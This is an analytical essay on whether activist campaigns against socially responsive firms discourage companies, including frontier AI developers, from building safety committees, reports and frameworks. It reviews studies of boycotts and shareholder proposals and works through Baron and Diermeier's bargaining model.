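# Whether targeting responsive firms discourages companies from building safety structures

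## What is the worry about targeting responsive firms?

Activists who want a company to change its conduct often press it directly, through boycotts, protests, bad publicity or shareholder resolutions, instead of asking a government to step in. They have little money and time, so they must choose which companies to press. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015), a study of corporate boycotts, found that companies that tried to build a reputable, socially responsible image became more vulnerable to activists, whereas most people would guess, and hope, that activists choose the worst offenders.

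The scholar Sharon Gilad reviewed an earlier version of that study for the online journal Jotwell in February 2013. She found the result odd because responsible firms attract pressure, respond to it and become more responsible still, while irresponsible firms attract little attention and so have little reason to improve. The finding about reputation did not trouble her because, she wrote, a good reputation mostly reflects profit and commercial success, and scholars already knew that movements seek out visible, admired firms. She was troubled that firms which had announced more socially responsible activities in the previous six months ran a higher risk of a boycott, though she allowed that this would matter less if such announcements are a poor guide to conduct and activists know it.

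In Gilad's account, the good firms at least keep improving. But managers can also see which companies activists pressure. If a safety committee or a candid public report makes a company a target, it may be safer to have neither. The deterrence effect occurs when companies build fewer, weaker or less visible structures for managing their social effects because they expect activists to target companies that have them.

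### Private politics and campaigns

The Stanford economist David Baron named this kind of conflict "private politics". Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, defined it as conflict and its resolution without reliance on the law or government. His plainest example, described in *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003), is a campaign against Coca-Cola. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace objected to the company's use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that contribute to global warming, in its drinks machines. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. Instead it called a boycott and urged the public to paste posters on the machines showing Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola then promised to stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

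A campaign is a demand on a company backed by a threat of harm and sometimes a promised reward. Baron's advice on picking a target seems to focus on weak points: the company sells to consumers, its customers can switch brands easily, it does visible damage, and it operates in many countries. He also tells activists to ask whether the company has an image they can exploit.

### Nike's committee and report

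A responsibility structure is a standing body, policy or report that a company uses to manage its social effects. Nike, which adopted two in 2001, is the main example in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015). From the 1970s to the 1990s, activists accused Nike of relying on sweatshop labour, and the company answered that it did not own the factories. In the late 1990s, students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with Nike. The company adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years.

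In October 2001 Nike (2001) released its first corporate responsibility report, which covered environmental sustainability, factory labour, diversity and community work. In the opening letter Nike's chairman, Philip Knight, conceded that the company had made "mistakes, more than most", and announced a new Corporate Responsibility Committee of the board. Its four independent directors were to review the company's plans and make recommendations on labour and environmental practices, community affairs and diversity. McDonnell and colleagues describe the Nike of 2015 as arguably among the companies most receptive to activists in its industry. Over twenty years it had given way on all but two of its shareholders' social proposals.

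Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the same kinds of structures. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. A safety team is the staff who do the assessing, such as OpenAI's preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but the company insists it still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A board safety committee is the structure most like Nike's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he would serve on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

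### Three claims, each of which may be false

Call a company that has built such structures an adopter, and one that has built few or none a laggard. The worry then joins three claims:

1. Activists target adopters more than laggards.
2. The extra pressure costs an adopter more than its structure brings.
3. Companies see this and build less.

A simple count of campaigns would mislead us about whether activists target adopters more, because the pressure may have come before the adoption, as it did at Nike. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009 and found that the more boycotts and shareholder proposals a firm had faced in one year, the more likely it was to set up a committee or start a report in the next. A list of adopters will therefore contain many companies that activists were already pursuing. Better evidence would follow the same company before and after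 it adopts and compare it with a similar company that did not.

The answer also depends on which firms one compares. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists most often target the firms that have been most willing to concede and those that have resisted hardest, and least often target firms in between. On that view, a responsive firm may have more trouble than a firm in the middle but no more than a resistant one. The oil industry around 2001 fits this pattern. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and another group launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil, which refused to address global warming, and their website contrasted it with companies like BP that had accepted the problem. BP had promised to cut its emissions and presented itself as a green company, but activists still put a resolution to its shareholders and attacked its plans to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge.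 A Greenpeace campaigner told the Wall Street Journal that BP's environmental branding gave the group the impetus to hold it to its "implicit promises". In late 2002 BP left the lobby group that was pressing to open the refuge.

Even if activists do target adopters more, an adopter can still benefit overall. One of the BP chief executive's assistants pointed out that petrol costs much the same everywhere, so drivers choose partly by what they think of the company. A committee may also catch a problem before it becomes a scandal. Firms must weigh these gains against the costs of campaigns, which researchers have had trouble measuring. Among the share-price studies that Baron collected, Davidson, Worrell and El-Jelly found that announcements of 40 boycotts lowered the targets' share prices, while Koku, Akhigbe and Springer found that the market value of 54 targets rose.

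Disclosing problems can also bring a company bad press. Nike's 2001 report drew headlines such as Common Dreams' *'We Blew It'* (2001), over a story that led with the company's admissions about child labour. A competitor that published no report would have given reporters no such admissions to quote. Knight seems to have recognised the problem, since his letter asked for a scorecard covering all of Nike's main competitors and a uniform standard for measuring them.

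To judge whether a safety structure pays off for a company, we would need to know what activist campaigns cost the company with the structure, what they would have cost without it, and what the structure earned or saved. One way it can fail to pay off is what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a company will not improve in advance because it cannot trust activists to leave it alone afterwards.

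The claim that companies see responsive firms targeted and build fewer safety structures is the hardest to check, because a committee that nobody set up leaves no trace. Amer and Bonardi observe that research on private politics has concentrated on how firms react once activists attack, although what firms do in anticipation may matter more. Anticipation can also encourage firms to improve. Baron compares campaigns to the presidential veto, which shapes many bills that no president ever vetoes, and thinks that many firms improve early to avoid becoming targets. Evidence for deterrence would be managers' testimony or internal papers, a drop in adoption among a company's peers after activists attack it, or structures that companies abandon after a campaign when nothing else explains the decision better.

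McDonnell and colleagues raise a similar worry in a footnote of their 2015 paper. They note that some observers had seen companies excluding more shareholder proposals, and suggest, without testing the idea, that firms which had opened up might be tightening access again in response to the activity their openness attracted. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that among the 300 firms the researchers studied, the share with a responsibility committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent between 1993 and 2009, and the share issuing a report rose from almost none to about 26 percent. Any deterrent effect did not stop these practices from spreading, though it may have slowed them.

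Nike's case shows how easily one could misread a retreat. McDonnell and colleagues write that the company began issuing an annual report in 2001 but did not issue another until 2005. In 1998 an environmental campaigner, Marc Kasky, had sued Nike, alleging that its public statements on labour standards were false, and in May 2002 the Supreme Court of California ruled that such statements could be treated as advertising. Nike appealed and withheld its report. One of its lawyers, Laurence Tribe, warned that under the ruling "Uttering even a word would become far more risky than simply keeping silent", according to Sustainability Reports' *California Ruling Means Nike Will Not Release Annual Corporate Responsibility Report*. The parties settled in September 2003 for $1.5 million, which went to workplace programmes. Nike still withheld its reports for 2002 and 2003 because the state law remained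 in force, and some commentators thought it was overreacting, according to 3BL Media's *Nike report bites the dust despite Kasky settlement*. In April 2005 Nike resumed reporting with a 108-page report and published a list of its contract factories (Nike 2005).

This looks a lot like deterrence, and an activist did cause it. But he worked through the courts, which Baron's definition of private politics excludes, and Nike feared legal liability. His suit also concerned Nike's public statements, not its committee.

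### Four things that are easy to confuse

Writers on the subject shift between four meanings of "responsive". A firm may have a safety structure, claim to be responsible, have a good reputation, or have conceded before. The worry is different for each.

In the 300-firm study, McDonnell and colleagues used documents to record structures. They counted a board committee if the company's annual statement to shareholders gave it oversight of social responsibility, social or public policy, or the environment, and they took reports from an international archive. A claim is only an announcement, which a company can make without having such a committee. Reputation is other people's opinion of the company. They measured general reputation with Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies, which is based on a survey of managers in the same industry. For reputation on social responsibility, they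 used an outside firm's ratings.

A firm counts as receptive if it has a record of conceding. McDonnell and colleagues measured receptivity by how firms treated shareholder proposals on social issues. A firm can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot. Their index runs from 1, for a firm that agreed to every proposal, to −1, for a firm that fought every one. Mead and Willamette Industries successfully fought environmental proposals in 2001. In 2003, Gillette agreed to a similar proposal, although the rules of the time would have let it exclude it.

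In the same data, the structures are barely correlated with the other traits. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | On Fortune's most admired list | Rated social responsibility | Record of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Responsibility report | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.03 |

These figures probably understate the links somewhat. About 72 percent of observations are exactly neutral on the conceding index, which leaves little variation to correlate, and the researchers had to estimate many missing responsibility ratings.

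A link between these structures and willingness to concede does appear over time. McDonnell and colleagues paired each firm that adopted a committee or report with a similar firm that did not, and a year later the adopters were 0.23 higher on the index. Most of that gap arose because the other firms became less willing to concede, while the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.09. The researchers attribute the link to reports giving outsiders information they can use and committees making particular directors answerable. A structure may therefore make a company an easier target later, even if no activist cares about the structure itself.

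King and McDonnell's boycott study measured firms' claims and reputation, not their structures. They offer two reasons why a responsible image exposes a firm. It raises expectations, so a lapse stands out and does more damage, and a well-regarded target brings activists more publicity. Both reasons depend on what outsiders can see, and a published report or an AI developer's system card shows them much more than a board committee that meets in private.

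## Do firms with responsibility structures draw more campaigns?

Companies invest in a responsible image partly in the hope that activists will go easier on a firm with a good record. Gilad's review in Jotwell describes two competing hypotheses that King and McDonnell tested on boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005. Under the "reputational halo" hypothesis, good deeds and a good reputation protect a company when it slips or when the public turns against business in general. The "reputational liability" hypothesis holds that they make an attack more likely. The results supported the liability hypothesis, since boycotts were more likely against firms with good reputations and against firms that had announced good deeds in the previous six months.

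King and McDonnell counted announcements, so their result applies to a responsibility structure only to the extent that the company publicises it. Outsiders learn about most board committees only from one paragraph in the company's annual statement to shareholders.

The six-month window also leaves it unclear whether the announcements or the activists' pressure came first. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, describe a full campaign as the last of several steps. Activists choose countries and industries, watch the companies in them, and criticise some of those companies online or in the press. Later they make a formal demand backed by a threat, and they launch a full campaign only if that fails. A company facing public criticism has good reason to advertise its good works, so some of the announcements that King and McDonnell counted may have been early replies to the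 activists who later called the boycott, rather than a cause of it.

There is also a problem with how researchers learn about boycotts. According to a Kellogg School of Management summary of King's research, he studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005, all of which had caught the attention of at least one of five national newspapers. Newspapers gave more coverage to boycotts of highly admired firms, which the summary puts down to such firms being "unusual targets". Since the years match, King and McDonnell probably relied on much the same record. If they did, a boycott of an admired company had a better chance of entering their data than an equally serious boycott of an obscure one. Part of the apparent risk of a good reputation would then come from what editors chose to print. (The phrase "unusual targets" need not contradict the finding that reputation raises the risk. Few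 companies are highly admired, so they can make up a small share of all targets while each of them runs a higher risk than an ordinary firm.)

Boycotts are rare. In the 300-firm study, McDonnell and colleagues counted 0.062 boycotts per firm per year, or about one every sixteen years for an average firm. If a busy half-year of announcements doubled that risk and the company kept announcing at that pace, it would face about one extra boycott every sixteen years. Social shareholder proposals were nearly eight times as common, at 0.47 per firm per year, so if responsibility structures do attract campaigns, most of the extra ones are likely to be proposals. Proposals are a milder kind of pressure. Under the rules of the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year could submit one, but the vote almost never binds the directors. Only four of the 1,181 proposals to the 250 largest US companies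 between 2006 and 2014 won a majority.

### Committees and reports

The 300-firm study has direct data on structures. The table gives its raw correlations between structures and campaigns, alongside the figures for company size.

| | Boycotts | Social shareholder proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility report | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Number of employees (log) | 0.22 | 0.37 |

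Firms with structures did draw more campaigns, and the link was stronger for proposals than for boycotts. But large companies are more likely to have a committee or a report, and they attract more of every kind of campaign. When size is held constant using the published correlations, the correlation with proposals falls from 0.25 to about 0.18 for committees and 0.20 for reports. The correlation with boycotts falls to about 0.07 and 0.06, which is close to zero. Firms with structures also appear in the news more, so controlling for press coverage would probably lower all four figures further.

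The remaining link does not show that the structure attracted the proposals. The same researchers found that activists had often been pressing these firms before they adopted anything, and a firm that drew many proposals last year tends to draw many this year. Reports also became more common over the period, so if activists were submitting more proposals to all firms by the later years, that trend alone would produce a link between proposals and reports.

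McDonnell and colleagues followed matched pairs of adopters and non-adopters for up to four years, but compared the firms' willingness to concede, not the number of campaigns they faced. Comparing how many campaigns the same pairs faced before and after adoption would settle much of the question, and the researchers have the yearly counts of boycotts and proposals to do it.

A responsibility report may at least give activists a basis for further demands. McDonnell and colleagues searched their archive for shareholder proposals that asked directly for a structure. They found none that asked for a committee and 194 that asked for a responsibility report or for more disclosure through one. Many of the 194 asked companies that already published reports to add material, so publishing a report evidently did not end the demands for disclosure. It is unclear whether those companies would have received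 fewer proposals without a report, since shareholders who care about disclosure can just as easily ask a company that has none.

### Companies that concede and companies that fight

Much of the worry concerns a company's record and not its committees: activists are supposed to return to firms that have given way before. McDonnell and colleagues compute their conceding index as follows. Let P be the number of proposals a firm agreed to in a year, N the number it asked the regulator for permission to leave off the ballot, and V the total it received. The score is

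- (P² − PN) / V² if the firm agreed to more than it fought,
- (PN − N²) / V² if it fought more than it agreed to,
- 0 if the two numbers are equal.

A firm that received four proposals, agreed to two, fought one and let shareholders vote on the other would score (4 − 2) / 16, or 0.125. A firm that agreed to its only proposal would score 1. When a firm received no proposals in a year, the researchers carried its last score forward, reasoning that activists go by what the firm did when someone last approached it.

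They then classified each firm in each year as resistant if its score was below zero, neutral if it was exactly zero, and receptive if it was above zero.

| Yearly average | Resistant | Neutral | Receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotts | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Social shareholder proposals | 1.46 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| On Fortune's most admired list | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| Employees (log) | 4.10 | 2.98 | 3.79 |
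| News articles (log) | 2.54 | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| Rated social responsibility | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Observations (one firm in one year) | 304 | 3,654 | 1,130 |

Activists targeted resistant firms most. These firms faced almost three times as many boycotts and more than twice as many proposals as receptive firms, which counts strongly against the view that activists mainly target receptive firms. Receptive firms still faced more than twice as many boycotts and proposals as neutral ones.

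Resistant firms were also bigger and more prominent. If the logarithms are natural, the typical resistant firm had about a third more employees and about two-thirds more news coverage than the typical receptive firm, and either difference could account for some of the extra campaigns. Pressure may also cause resistance. A company may find it easiest to talk to the people who sent it a single proposal, but it has more reason to refer proposals to its lawyers if it receives six.

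The neutral group is harder to interpret, because a firm that has never received a social proposal has no responses to score and no earlier score to carry forward. The three groups add up to 5,088 observations, nearly all of the 5,100 that 300 firms over seventeen years could yield, so the researchers must have given these firms a score, and zero is the only one that makes sense. The neutral group would then combine firms that had never received a proposal with firms that let all their proposals go to a vote. That would make neutral firms look untargeted whatever activists think of neutrality. McDonnell and colleagues reran their main analyses without the years in which a firm received no proposal, and the results held, but those analyses concern adoption and willingness to concede, not this comparison.

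Another weakness is that the researchers measure both the score and the number of challenges over the previous year. The averages may describe the year in which a firm earned its score rather than what activists did after seeing it.

The coding problem affects the comparison between receptive and neutral firms, but not the one between receptive and resistant firms, because a firm must have received at least one proposal to be classed as receptive or resistant. So the table gives a fairly solid reason to doubt that conceding attracts more campaigns than resisting, but only a weak reason to think that conceding attracts more than doing neither.

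In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell and colleagues develop a theory of this pattern from two lines of research that seem to contradict each other. Some research suggests that activists target firms that have conceded before, because those firms are likely to concede again under little pressure, while other research suggests that they target firms that refuse, because refusal provokes outrage that draws supporters. McDonnell and colleagues argue that both are right, so the risk of being targeted is U-shaped, with the most and least receptive firms at greatest risk. They tested this on 300 large firms over fifteen years.

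The averages in the 2015 table form a lopsided U, with the resistant side far higher than the receptive side. The same paper gives a correlation of −0.01 between a firm's score and the number of challenges it faced. This doesn't show that activists ignore the record, because a correlation only picks up straight-line relationships and a U can produce a figure near zero. The numbers fit the theory, but it is less clear how much they support it. The same three researchers wrote both papers, apparently with much the same data, and companies that activists had never approached would sit in the low middle of the U. A better test would leave those companies out and compare firms that let proposals go to a vote with firms that conceded and firms that fought.

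If the U-shape is real, the effect of becoming more receptive depends on how receptive a company was to begin with. A firm that has fought every proposal should see fewer campaigns once it begins to negotiate, while a firm that has not been targeted should see more if it publicly signals that it is willing to listen. The second kind of firm has more reason to hesitate before setting up a committee, and it is also more common, since most observations in the sample are neutral.

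### Which activists choose which firms

*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) found that traditional activist groups rely on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors rely more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Boycotts and protests were associated with more media attention. Lawsuits and shareholder votes drew little press attention but were associated with investors seeing the company as risky.

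McDonnell and colleagues took their proposals from the archive of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which began in 1971 as a coalition of religious organisations and now includes institutional investors and campaign groups. Its members read annual statements and responsibility reports, so they are probably more likely to notice a company's structures than a group that needs a famous brand to campaign against. The 300-firm figures fit this explanation, since structures are linked more strongly to proposals than to boycotts, although rare events like boycotts tend to give weak correlations anyway.

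The division between the groups is not strict. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, best known for its protests, reported in 2010 that it held stock in over 80 companies so that it could submit resolutions, and it wrote them in graphic language to get press coverage. The companies they target also overlap, since firms that faced boycotts in the 300-firm study tended to receive shareholder proposals as well, with a correlation of 0.30.

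Pressure can also come from people who want a company to do less. Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company and push its managers to raise the return to shareholders. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2021) argues that when a company signals its social responsibility to customers and employees, it also signals to these funds that it may be spending shareholders' money on other things. Such a fund doesn't care whether the company lives up to its responsibility report, and may well want it to stop producing one. The risk of attracting these funds gives managers a reason not to build responsibility structures, separate from the risk of boycotts or protests, and improving the company's conduct would not remove it.

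There is also evidence that bad conduct draws campaigns. Breitinger and Bonardi describe a study in which Rehbein, Waddock and Graves examined 1,944 labour and environmental resolutions at 600 US firms in the 1990s and found that companies with worse social performance received significantly more of them. The 300-firm study found a very weak correlation in the same direction (−0.08) between an outside agency's rating of a firm's social responsibility and the number of proposals the firm received. The rating hardly differed between resistant, neutral and receptive firms.

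These results are compatible with King and McDonnell's, because a company's conduct can differ from its announcements. A company could announce a great deal, behave badly, and attract activists on both grounds. Gilad raised this possibility when she allowed that activists may see through corporate rhetoric. It would also make the finding about announcements much less worrying, because activists would be targeting companies that talked more responsibly than they behaved, and a company whose conduct matched its announcements would be at less risk.

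Size and visibility are the most consistent predictors of which companies activists target. Breitinger and Bonardi studied everyday criticism of 451 multinational companies on the internet and in the media between 2006 and 2009, to test whether activists act as monitors, who look for harm wherever it occurs, or as strategists, who look for companies whose names will attract attention. The criticism fell mostly on large and visible companies that sell consumer goods such as food and clothing, or that work in controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. It also fell more on companies from countries with high living standards and education levels, whereas monitors should concentrate on places where weak institutions let companies behave badly. They conclude that even routine criticism is strategic, and that activists will leave many companies without much scrutiny.

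Setting up a committee may only slightly change the number of campaigns a large consumer brand faces, because activists would have come anyway, drawn by its size and industry, which it can do little about. A committee could matter more for a little-known company, if a public commitment is what brings it to activists' notice.

### Why a sympathetic company makes a good target

The environmental group Rainforest Action Network is the best example of how activists choose targets in practice. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) describes its campaign to stop logging in old-growth forests. Timber companies such as Boise Cascade had no public face, so the group first targeted their customers. Kinko's, the copy-shop chain, decided that the group's demands matched its own environmental policies and quickly pledged to stop buying products made from old-growth timber.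 Among home improvement stores, the group began with Home Depot because it was the largest and fastest growing and had a strong brand. After Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth lumber, the group moved on to Lowe's.

For Lowe's, it prepared advertisements aimed at women, who were more sympathetic to the cause, made most home remodelling decisions and were the customers Lowe's courted. Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements ran. Boise Cascade, faced with losing part of its market, then gave up logging in old-growth forests.

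Baron and Diermeier give two reasons for concentrating on a single firm even when the aim is to change an industry. Supporters can easily avoid one brand of petrol but would find it very hard to avoid petrol altogether. And once one firm has conceded, its competitors may change in order not to be next. The second reason makes it useful to begin with a firm that will concede, and an existing policy can be a good sign of that, as it was at Kinko's. However, the group chose Home Depot and Lowe's for their brands, growth and customers, not for any record of responsibility.

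A firm may also concede easily because it has a bad reputation. The group later campaigned against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects, and several large banks gave way. Alan Murray of the Wall Street Journal explained that after three years of scandal the banks had "neither the courage nor the credibility" to resist. The group had started that campaign two years before the scandals became public, so it did not choose the banks because of them, but the scandals seem to have helped. Activists therefore cannot tell from a record of conceding whether a company is conscientious or merely weak.

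The most often cited example of the worry about responsive firms is the group's campaign on car fuel economy, which targeted Ford rather than the larger General Motors. Ford's chairman, William Clay Ford Jr., was known as an environmentalist, and the company had promised to make its sport utility vehicles more efficient and then backed away from the promise. The chairman's sympathy made a concession more likely. An activist group has to carry out a full campaign only if the target refuses, so pressing a company that is likely to agree takes fewer resources. His views also let the group present Ford as failing to do what its own leader believed in, which it could not have done with General Motors.

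But Ford also had the worst average fuel economy of any major carmaker's fleet, so a group that cared only about fuel and knew nothing about the chairman could have chosen the same target. The case therefore cannot show that Ford's image was decisive. It may even show that a responsible image and poor performance attract campaigns most when combined, because a lapse stands out in the way King and McDonnell describe only if the company also has a responsible image.

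Companies that fight activists face more campaigns than companies that give way to them, and companies with poor social performance receive more shareholder resolutions. This evidence contradicts the broad premise that activists press responsible companies more than irresponsible ones. Among large US firms between 1993 and 2009, those with committees and reports did draw more campaigns, but the link is modest, appears mostly in shareholder proposals, and may exist partly or entirely because the campaigns came first.

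The evidence that responsibility efforts draw campaigns is strongest for public claims. Among large, well-known firms, one that advertises its responsibility and falls short is probably a more attractive target than one that behaves equally badly and claims nothing. Weaker evidence suggests that a firm activists have so far left alone may draw more attention once it shows that it will negotiate. In either case, a public commitment that a company may not keep puts it at greater risk of a campaign than a committee that quietly does its work.

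## When would being targeted make a firm regret adopting?

Whether a firm profits from adopting a structure depends partly on how much the campaigns it attracts cost the firm. Baron and Diermeier built a mathematical model that can be used to calculate that cost. They circulated it as a working paper in 2005 and published the journal article in 2007. In its simplest form, the model has one activist, one firm and one campaign.

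### A campaign as an offer

The number x represents the firm's conduct, such as the wages in its factories or how far it has cut pollution. Better conduct pleases the activist but lowers the firm's profit. The firm starts at x₀. The activist demands a level of conduct D, offering a reward r if the firm agrees and threatening a harm h if it refuses. Rewards include public praise, a seal of approval and a credible promise not to target the firm again. Harms include boycotts, demonstrations, criticism of individual executives and efforts to discourage students from working for the firm.

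A firm that cares only about money concedes when

profit at D + r ≥ profit at x₀ − h.

The activist raises its demand until conceding would hurt the firm as much as refusing, because asking for less would waste part of its threat. The firm therefore ends up worse off by h either way, which is why Baron and Diermeier call a campaign "similar to extortion." People sign ordinary contracts because both sides gain, but the firm would have preferred never to hear from the activist.

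Some firms never make this calculation because they refuse on principle to give in to pressure. The activist cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it faces. It assigns probability p to the firm being responsive, meaning that the firm will concede if the offer is good enough. A higher p leads the activist to make a bigger threat and use it to demand more, because it gives up little by threatening a firm that will almost certainly concede.

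To get exact answers, Baron and Diermeier work through an example in which each unit of better conduct is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η. Delivering a reward of r costs the activist αr², and delivering a harm of h costs it βh², so large rewards and harms are disproportionately expensive. The activist's best campaign is then:

- change demanded: D − x₀ = γ(pα + (1 − p)β) / (2η²αβ(1 − p))
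- reward: r = γ / (2ηα)
- harm: h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

Compared with leaving the firm alone, the activist gains G = ½pγ(D − x₀). If γ, η, α and β all equal 1, one unit of better conduct costs the firm one unit of profit, and the formulas give these figures:

| p | Change demanded | Reward | Harm (also the firm's loss) | Activist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
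| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the demand rises from 0.71 to 1.25 and the firm's loss from 0.21 to 0.75. At 0.6, conceding costs the firm 1.25 in profit and earns it a reward of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.75, which equals the harm it would suffer by refusing. The activist's gain grows 3.5-fold, so if it can run only one campaign, it will choose the firm with the higher p.

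The rise at the top of the table is too steep to take literally, because at p = 1 the formulas give an unlimited demand and an unlimited threat, while real activists have budgets. When Baron and Diermeier let donations limit the budget, demand and harm grow only in proportion to p, so doubling p doubles the firm's loss. In a 2006 draft, they added that at a high enough p the activist would rather not punish a firm that refuses, because punishment is so expensive. Firms with such a high p will therefore face something milder than the full threat.

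### What a structure changes

The firm's current conduct, x₀, does not appear in the formulas for harm and gain. Suppose a firm with p = 0.6 improves its conduct by 0.5 before any activist arrives. The activist then demands 0.5 more than it otherwise would have, and the harm, the reward and the gain stay the same. In this example, good conduct neither attracts nor prevents a campaign. A responsibility structure makes a firm more attractive to the activist only if it changes one of the other quantities.

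The obvious candidate is p. Baron and Diermeier list corporate responsibility policies among the things that can give a firm a reputation for being soft. They also cite Paul Argenti's study of Starbucks, in which interviews with the campaign group Global Exchange suggested that the company's emphasis on social responsibility had made it a better target on fair-trade coffee than a larger company without that emphasis. An activist who takes a committee as a sign of responsiveness may well be right, since adopters in the 300-firm study ended up more willing to concede than similar firms without a structure.

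A structure could also change β, the cost of doing harm. Rainforest Action Network preferred Ford to General Motors as a target partly because Ford sold cars mainly under one well-known name, and partly because other groups were already pressing it. Both made Ford easier to hurt. A candid report like Nike's might also make a firm easier to hurt. If it halved β for a firm with p = 0.3, the firm's loss would double, from 0.21 to 0.43. Under the halo hypothesis, goodwill could raise β instead.

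Adopting can also hurt a firm by lowering η, its cost of improving, because the activist may raise its demand by enough to outweigh the saving. A committee with a budget and trained staff should lower η. If η falls from 1 to 0.8 at p = 0.3, the activist raises its demand from 0.71 to 1.12, and the firm's loss rises from 0.21 to 0.27.

When would the firm regret adopting? Let b be what the structure brings in after paying for itself, leaving campaigns aside. Let t₁ and t₀ be the chances of a campaign with and without the structure, and h₁ and h₀ the losses if one comes. The firm regrets adopting if

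b < t₁h₁ − t₀h₀.

If a campaign is certain either way and the structure raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, b must be at least 0.54 for the structure to be worth adopting. Most firms are targeted far less often. If the structure raises p by the same amount and doubles the chance of a campaign from 10 to 20 percent, b need only reach 0.13. A company that activists rarely approach can therefore look responsive without regretting it, even if doing so makes each campaign far worse.

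The finding that better conduct changes nothing depends on the example being linear. Baron and Diermeier call the effect on the activist's gain ambiguous in the general case, but their assumptions seem to settle it. They assume that the activist values each further improvement no more than the last, and that each costs the firm at least as much as the one before. Combined with the conditions for the best campaign, these assumptions imply that better conduct never raises the activist's gain, and lowers it if the value of further improvements strictly falls or their cost strictly rises. A firm that has already made the cheap and valuable changes leaves the activist with changes that are worth less and harder to extract. Real improvement should therefore give a firm some protection, but a structure that only makes it look responsive gives none.

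A lower cost of rewarding firms is the only change in the activist's costs that does not hurt the firm. If α falls from 1 to 0.5 at p = 0.6, the demand rises from 1.25 to 1.75, but the reward grows by the same amount, so the firm still loses 0.75. In principle, an activist who found a less costly way to reward companies could get more from adopters without giving them more cause for regret. Baron and Diermeier doubt that many have found one. They report that Rainforest Action Network does not believe its praise helps a company, and that seals of approval need constant auditing.

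### The hold-up problem

Suppose the firm with p = 0.6 expects a campaign and offers to improve first. The activist should accept any improvement worth at least as much to it as the campaign, after allowing for the campaign's expense and chance of failure. In the example, the smallest such improvement is p/2 times the demand, or 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. The firm gives up 0.375 instead of losing 0.75, and the activist gets the value of its campaign without running one, so it can spend its money on another company.

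Such a deal exists as long as β/α, the cost of delivering harm relative to rewards, is at most (2 − p)/(1 − p). At p = 0.6, harm can cost up to 3.5 times as much as rewards. Above that limit, the firm has so little to fear from a campaign that it prefers to wait for one.

But the firm has to move first, and nothing in the model stops the activist from campaigning after the firm has improved. The activist's gain does not depend on the firm's conduct, so the improved firm is as attractive a target as before. The activist demands another 1.25 on top of the 0.375. The firm loses 0.375 on the early improvement and 0.75 in the campaign, for a total of 1.125, when it would have lost only 0.75 by doing nothing. A firm that foresees this does nothing. The activist is also worse off, because it must now pay for a campaign to get what the firm would have given voluntarily.

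A trustworthy activist solves this problem but removes only part of the penalty for looking responsive. With all four parameters at 1, a firm with p = 0.3 can avoid a campaign by giving up 0.11, while a firm with p = 0.6 must give up 0.375. The gap of 0.27 is exactly half the gap of 0.54 when both firms go through a campaign.

Baron and Diermeier suggest that reputation can give activists a reason to keep their word. Activist groups run many more campaigns than any one company faces, so they have more chances to build a good record and more to lose by damaging it. In the 2006 draft, Baron and Diermeier model the campaign as one of an endless series and find that an activist who cares enough about the future will deliver the rewards and harms it announced. However, one group's good record does not bind other groups. After Starbucks made concessions to moderate activists, more radical ones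 put pressure on it.

Trust also affects how firms behave once a campaign has begun. In an extension of the model, the firm can resist, for example by giving customers its own account of the dispute, and each side has some chance of winning. If the activist will exploit a victory by demanding as much as it can, even a responsive firm fights. If the activist can commit to restraint, the responsive firm concedes at once and only the recalcitrant one fights. Being able to resist can also lead the activist to demand less, which limits the damage from looking responsive. Where resistance costs the firm a fixed amount per unit of effort, a firm with p = 0.6 that defeats half of all campaigns quickly faces the same demand, 0.71, as a firm with p = 0.3 that cannot resist at all.

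Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, assumes that activists can't make promises and finds that many firms still improve in advance. Unlike in the earlier model, a campaign's chance of success depends on the firm's conduct as well as its vulnerability. A firm can therefore improve until a campaign against it is no longer worth the trouble, without relying on a promise from activists. The hold-up problem in the earlier model thus comes partly from assuming that good conduct doesn't make a campaign less likely to succeed.

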